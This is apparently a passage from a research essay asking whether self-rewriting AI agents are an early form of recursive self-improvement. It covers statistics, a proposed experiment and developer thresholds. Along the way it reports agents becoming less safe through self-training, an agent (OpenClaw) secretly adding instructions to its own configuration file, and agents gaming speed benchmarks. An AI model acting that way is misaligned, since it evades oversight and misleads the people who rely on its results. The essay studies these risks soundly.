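where h(A) is the harm A would cause and Mₜ is what an observer has learned by time t. The product is acceptable if this expected harm is no higher than a chosen limit ε. Suppose the limit is 1 on some scale of harm, and an observer estimates 0.5 for the tenth agent in a run and 3 for the eightieth. Approving the tenth agent would then be reasonable, but the approval shouldn't extend to its descendants.

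The definition shows how a safety judgement can fail, but not that failure is likely. An open-ended system's outputs become harder to predict, but not necessarily more harmful. Sheth and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their argument about alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Current self-rewriting agents are only partly open-ended, and Sheth and colleagues say such systems may have the same risks in a weaker form.

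The authors doubt that people will always be able to trace how a behaviour arose, since early changes can have cascading effects. A lineage lists the edits but doesn't show which combination of them caused a problem. In another report they cite, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both OpenClaw cases are second-hand reports, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

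Supporters of open-endedness accept much of this. Hughes and colleagues describe solutions to the safety problems as "minimum specifications" for a system worth building. But they disagree about the order of work. Because the solutions may depend on how the system is designed, they want research on safety and open-endedness to happen together. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments fit that approach. They are also consistent with a ban on early deployment, since Zhang and colleagues kept the evolved agents out of real development work.

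### Agents whose behaviour gets worse

Experiments on other self-modifying systems suggest that safe behaviour can decline without anyone attacking the system or rewarding harm. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested language models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves, and found that every model became less safe. The researchers also measured safety every ten training steps on HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, and concluded that the losses accumulated gradually.

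That result is mainly relevant to the proposal to let agents rewrite their training code, because the training changed the models' weights. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies agents closer to the existing systems, which build up a memory of past tasks while the model stays frozen. In one experiment, agents practised on harmless household tasks, and the researchers measured how often attacks using a separate set of harmful instructions succeeded before and after the practice. They describe the overall effect across their experiments as "safety degradation". If ordinary practice can have this effect through memory alone, freezing the model doesn't guarantee that the agent's behaviour will stay stable.

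Neither experiment tested a Darwin Gödel Machine agent, and a memory of household tasks is quite different from a better file editor. *SEABench* (2026) also criticises earlier research on this kind of decline for comparing average safety before and after a system changed itself. That comparison can't show whether a particular self-modification caused a particular failure or the failure happened by chance. The benchmark is instead designed to trace failures to specific changes in agents that revise their memory, skills and control files over a long period.

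If a self-rewriting agent did something harmful, researchers could retrieve its parent from the archive and run both on the same task, several times each because model output varies. If only the child repeated the harmful behavior, the edit between them would be the likely cause.

However, evidence of worsening behaviour doesn't favour the early-loop view, because a harmful change can last and affect later behaviour even if the agent gets no better at improving itself. A loop that soon stops gaining capability could still become less safe.

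A policy that permitted weak self-improvement loops and restricted strong ones wouldn't guarantee safety, because weak loops could still be unsafe. It would also be hard to enforce, since Chen and colleagues found no established method for showing that a training loop is not improving itself beyond a given threshold.

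## Observations that would tell the two views apart

A policy that permits weak self-improvement loops and restricts strong ones requires observations that distinguish them. The same observations would help settle whether self-rewriting agents are an early form of recursive self-improvement. A higher benchmark score doesn't distinguish the two views, because both predict it.

| Observation | If the early-loop view is right | If the bounded-search view is right | Evidence in late 2026 |
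|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement@k rises over many generations | Later meta agents keep beating earlier ones from the same start | It rises a few times, then stops | One clear step for self-rewriting agents; no long series |
| Self-editing's lead over a fixed editor widens with each base model | The lead grows | The lead stays level or shrinks | Nobody appears to have measured it across models |
| Long runs keep gaining on held-out tasks with room to improve | Gains continue for hundreds of edits | Gains fade while many tasks remain unsolved | Gains mostly come early |
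| Self-editing beats plain repeated sampling at equal cost | A clear lead that grows with the budget | Little or no lead | Small leads; few studies match the costs |
| Each further point costs less | The cost falls for at least part of a run | The cost rises almost from the start | It falls between systems, but rose within one run |
| Agents make changes that no human scaffold already had | Such changes appear and engineers adopt them | Agents recombine known techniques | No clear example |
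| Agent-made changes enter the training of the next model | They do, and the next model makes better ones | They are rare, small or dependent on people's direction | Small savings; no systematic reporting |

The rows on improvement@k and the fixed editor are the most directly relevant to the dispute because they concern how well a system improves agents. Results in the other rows can support the early-loop view for reasons that have little to do with self-editing.

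### How the predictions stand

Improvement@k is the gain that one unchanging meta agent produces in k attempts. A long series of rising scores across successive meta agents would be the best evidence for the early-loop view, but researchers mostly have single comparisons. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a comparison from MetaRSI, a system that changes data and training pipelines. Its researchers made two copies of the same system and improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated one. With equal budgets, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. Another study they list tried the meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 on the same first task agent and found an improvement, but its paper doesn't state that the budgets were equal. Five rounds are also too few to show whether a rise would last or stop by the tenth round.

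Such a series can mislead if later meta agents inherit answers. In a system called SwarmRSI, agents inherited research notes that contained parts of solutions to the new tasks, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng didn't count its comparison as one from identical starting points.

Long runs have mostly given results closer to the bounded-search prediction. In ECG-RSI, which also revises a data pipeline, the error rate on the tasks that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the gains in successive rounds were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, and three of the benchmarks got worse in the last round. Another system, DataFoundry, did best after two rounds, and a third round cut its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3. Neither system rewrites its own scaffold, and shrinking gains don't prove that an improver has stopped getting better. But these results show why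 a test has to continue beyond the first few successes.

Repeated sampling, which means generating many edits and keeping the best, is a simple alternative to building on earlier edits for many rounds. In each of Darzi and colleagues' runs, the model first wrote 96 edits, half of them to the starting scaffold and half to 24 of its children. Keeping the best of the 96 produced 41% to 67% of the gain that Huxley-Gödel selection achieved, depending on the model and benchmark. Huxley-Gödel selection finished 1.4 to 3.4 points ahead, but scoring the 96 edits took only 66% to 72% as many test attempts, so its lead may be smaller when both methods use the same number.

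The cost of gaining a benchmark point has fallen sharply across experiments. The original Darwin Gödel Machine run cost about $730 for each point gained on SWE-bench Verified. When Ren and colleagues ran the same method on SWE-bench Pro with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each point cost about $1.70, and their own method, ELITE, reduced that to about $0.31. The exact ratio means little because the tasks differ.

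Most of that fall came from cheaper models and from people designing better outer loops. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, for example, identifies testing as the main bottleneck and replaces much of it with a language model that compares proposed edits in pairs. A statistical model turns the wins and losses into a ranking, and only the most promising agents attempt the benchmark tasks. This method, which people invented, beats earlier tree searches on Polyglot at lower cost. Researchers could remove the effect of falling prices by tracking the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard at constant prices, as Burtsev proposes in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

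The resources needed for each gain within a run are more informative. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues scored afterwards, most of the gain came in the first two of ten generations. If every generation used the same resources, each point of gain took about 17 times as much in the other eight. In AIDE², where a fixed production agent wrote every rewrite, Srikanth and colleagues report successes at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. After the first two, a success came about every 16 steps, with no steady trend. A self-editing agent would have to do better than that to show that its editing had improved.

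New ideas are harder to judge. AIDE²'s final agent chooses between strategies with a rule that Srikanth and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper. Every five steps it also develops its best solution so far under a different strategy, and it is hard to say whether that combination is new. Another addition was meant to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed the choice when the researchers replayed it over the test runs. An unfamiliar feature is therefore weak evidence unless removing it lowers the score. Even a useful new idea would not settle the dispute, because an ordinary search can also find things that people have missed. It would mainly be evidence against the claim that the search retrieves published techniques from the model.

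Sarma and colleagues found that laboratories don't systematically report their use of agent-made changes in training new models, so outsiders can't yet tell whether that use is increasing. A single such change would be weak evidence, since AlphaEvolve already produced one that cut training time by 1%. For the early-loop view to hold, each model must contribute more to training its successor than the previous model did, without people doing more of the work.

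### How chance affects small tests

Suppose an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks. The standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At a score of 50%, the standard error is 6.5 points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. The standard error of the difference between two agents' scores is about 1.4 times as large.

| Tasks | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference | Average inflation of the best of 80 |
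|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 points | 9.1 points | 15.7 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | 8.6 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 6.1 points |

The last column is based on 80 hypothetical agents that are equally good and whose scores differ only by chance. The highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. If each agent's true success rate is 50%, the top score on 60 tasks would therefore be about 66%.

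Real agents attempt the same tasks, which reduces this effect. Suppose every agent always solves 20 of the 60 tasks, never solves another 20, and has an even chance on each of the rest. Luck then affects only the last 20 tasks, and it inflates the winner's score by about nine points. That is far less than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain, but much more than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the better of its rivals, which was two tasks in 60, or about three points.

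Chen, Zhu and Zheng found this kind of inflation in Athanor, another self-improving system. When 23 of its best candidates were retested, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones in 19 cases. Chance alone would produce about 11 or 12.

Researchers can avoid inflating the winner's score by choosing the winner on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. They can also reduce noise by comparing two agents task by task. If the agents get different results on only 12 of 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores falls from 9.1 points to 5.8. But only repeated runs can show whether a lucky early edit explains a result.

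### A decisive experiment

The most useful single experiment would measure whether the advantage of self-editing grows as base models improve. It could work as follows:

1. Three models from one developer, released about a year apart, serve as editors. A separate model solves the tasks in every run, so a better solver can't be mistaken for a better editor.
2. Every run starts from the same good human-designed agent, such as mini-SWE-agent, divided into a task agent and a meta agent. It should solve about half the tasks, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.
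3. In the self-editing arm, the meta agent may rewrite both itself and the task agent. In the fixed-editor arm, the first meta agent makes every change to the task agent. In the sampling arm, the first meta agent writes many separate edits to the first task agent and never builds on an earlier one.
4. For each editing model, all three arms get the same number of tokens for writing edits and the same 800 attempts at tasks.
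5. Each combination of arm and model gets twelve runs, or 108 in all.
6. Each run's winner attempts 400 fresh tasks, which people wrote after the newest model's training data ended. No run may use these tasks to choose between agents.
7. The researchers save the meta agent halfway through each self-editing run and at the end. They then compare it with the first meta agent by giving each the same starting task agent and measuring improvement@20.

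Before the last step, the researchers would have to delete any stored solutions. They should also decide in advance how to analyse the results, since three models and three arms give them many comparisons to choose from.

Starting from mini-SWE-agent would answer the objection that the original runs began with a crude agent and would give the fixed editor good tools.

Automatic tests should score the tasks, because a model acting as judge may have the same blind spots as the agents. In a self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, for example, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy on a hidden exact check stayed at 20%. A few extra runs should shuffle the search scores before the outer loop uses them. Any gain in those runs would show how much improvement the procedure appears to produce without useful feedback.

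Twelve runs are enough to detect a large effect. Final scores in Darzi and colleagues' experiments varied between runs with a standard deviation of roughly two to five points. If it is four points here, the lead of self-editing over the fixed editor has a standard error of

4 × √(2/12) ≈ 1.6 points.

The change in that lead from one model to another is calculated from four groups of runs, so its standard error is about 2.3 points. An increase from 3 points with the oldest model to 10 with the newest would be hard to attribute to chance, but an increase from 3 to 6 could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting the smaller increase would take about 56 runs in each group.

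If the early-loop view is right, the lead should widen from one model to the next, and the meta agents saved at the end should beat those saved halfway through. If the bounded-search view is right, the lead should stay level or shrink, and the later meta agents should stop improving even though many tasks remain unsolved. Comparison with the sampling arm would show whether building on earlier edits helped at all.

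The result could also be mixed. Newer models might make better edits in every arm while self-editing kept its three-point lead. Better models would then strengthen the search, but the agents' changes to themselves would contribute no more than before. That would count against the early-loop view of self-rewriting agents but would be little evidence on whether AI will speed up research in a whole laboratory.

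The experiment looks affordable. Ren and colleagues estimate that a Darwin Gödel Machine run with Qwen-3.7-Plus cost $125, including 820 attempts at tasks. If each improvement@20 test needs about as many attempts as a main run, the tests would add the equivalent of another 108 runs, bringing the total to $27,000. Trying the winners on the fresh tasks would add about $13,000, for a total of about $40,000. That is less than twice the price of the single original SWE-bench run, although using expensive frontier models as editors would raise it. Srikanth and colleagues found more repetitions of their own comparison too costly, but their agents carried out whole machine-learning projects, which cost more to run than small software repairs.

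Three models from one company would still be a short series, so a widening lead would be much more convincing if a second team also found it with another developer's models.

### Thresholds that developers have set

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described signs of faster AI research that they treat as a warning. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained pace of two years' progress in one year. According to Rodriguez, the company now says it has crossed that threshold.

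The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI complete a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

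These thresholds are sensible for a safety policy to track, but a company could cross all of them, except perhaps the superhuman scientist, without any agent rewriting itself. The company could train a better model, put it in a scaffold that engineers wrote, and give it to researchers who still choose the experiments. Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold in roughly this way, since employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

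Extra computing power or staff can also raise the pace, so Burtsev recommends estimating the loop's strength over successive development cycles instead. Conversely, a self-rewriting agent could pass the proposed experiment while its developer's overall pace hardly changed, because scaffolds are only a small part of AI research.

The thresholds would be more useful in this dispute if companies also recorded whether a person or an agent proposed each change that enters a training run, who wrote the code, and how much the change helped. If agents proposed 5% of the accepted changes with one model and 20% with the next, while the company's standards for accepting changes stayed the same, that would be evidence of a strengthening loop. To find out whether self-editing had contributed, the company could run the new model in the old scaffold and see how much of the increase remained.

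### Observations that would change neither side's mind

Another record on SWE-bench or Polyglot wouldn't tell the two views apart, because proponents of the early-loop view would see progress and their critics would credit the new base model. A plateau in scores while the base model stays fixed would also fit both views, since the bounded-search view predicts it and the early-loop view allows for it until a better model arrives. The share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't help either, because AI can write nearly all the code for a research programme that people direct.

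An unexpected improvement can fit both views. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether AIDE²'s agents gamed their scores when writing fast routines for graphics chips. They measured how often a routine did well in an isolated speed test without a matching benefit in real training code. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent, although the loop had never selected for a lower rate. The drop might have come from an agent understanding its work better, or from an ordinary search making it more careful.

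Both views can also be reconciled with almost any single result. Someone who expects the loop to strengthen can always wait for the next model, and someone who calls it a search can say that every finite series of gains ends somewhere. The proposed experiment would settle more if each side said beforehand which results would count against its view. Proponents could agree, for instance, that a lead that stayed below three points over three generations of models would count against theirs, and sceptics could agree to the same for a lead that grew beyond ten points.
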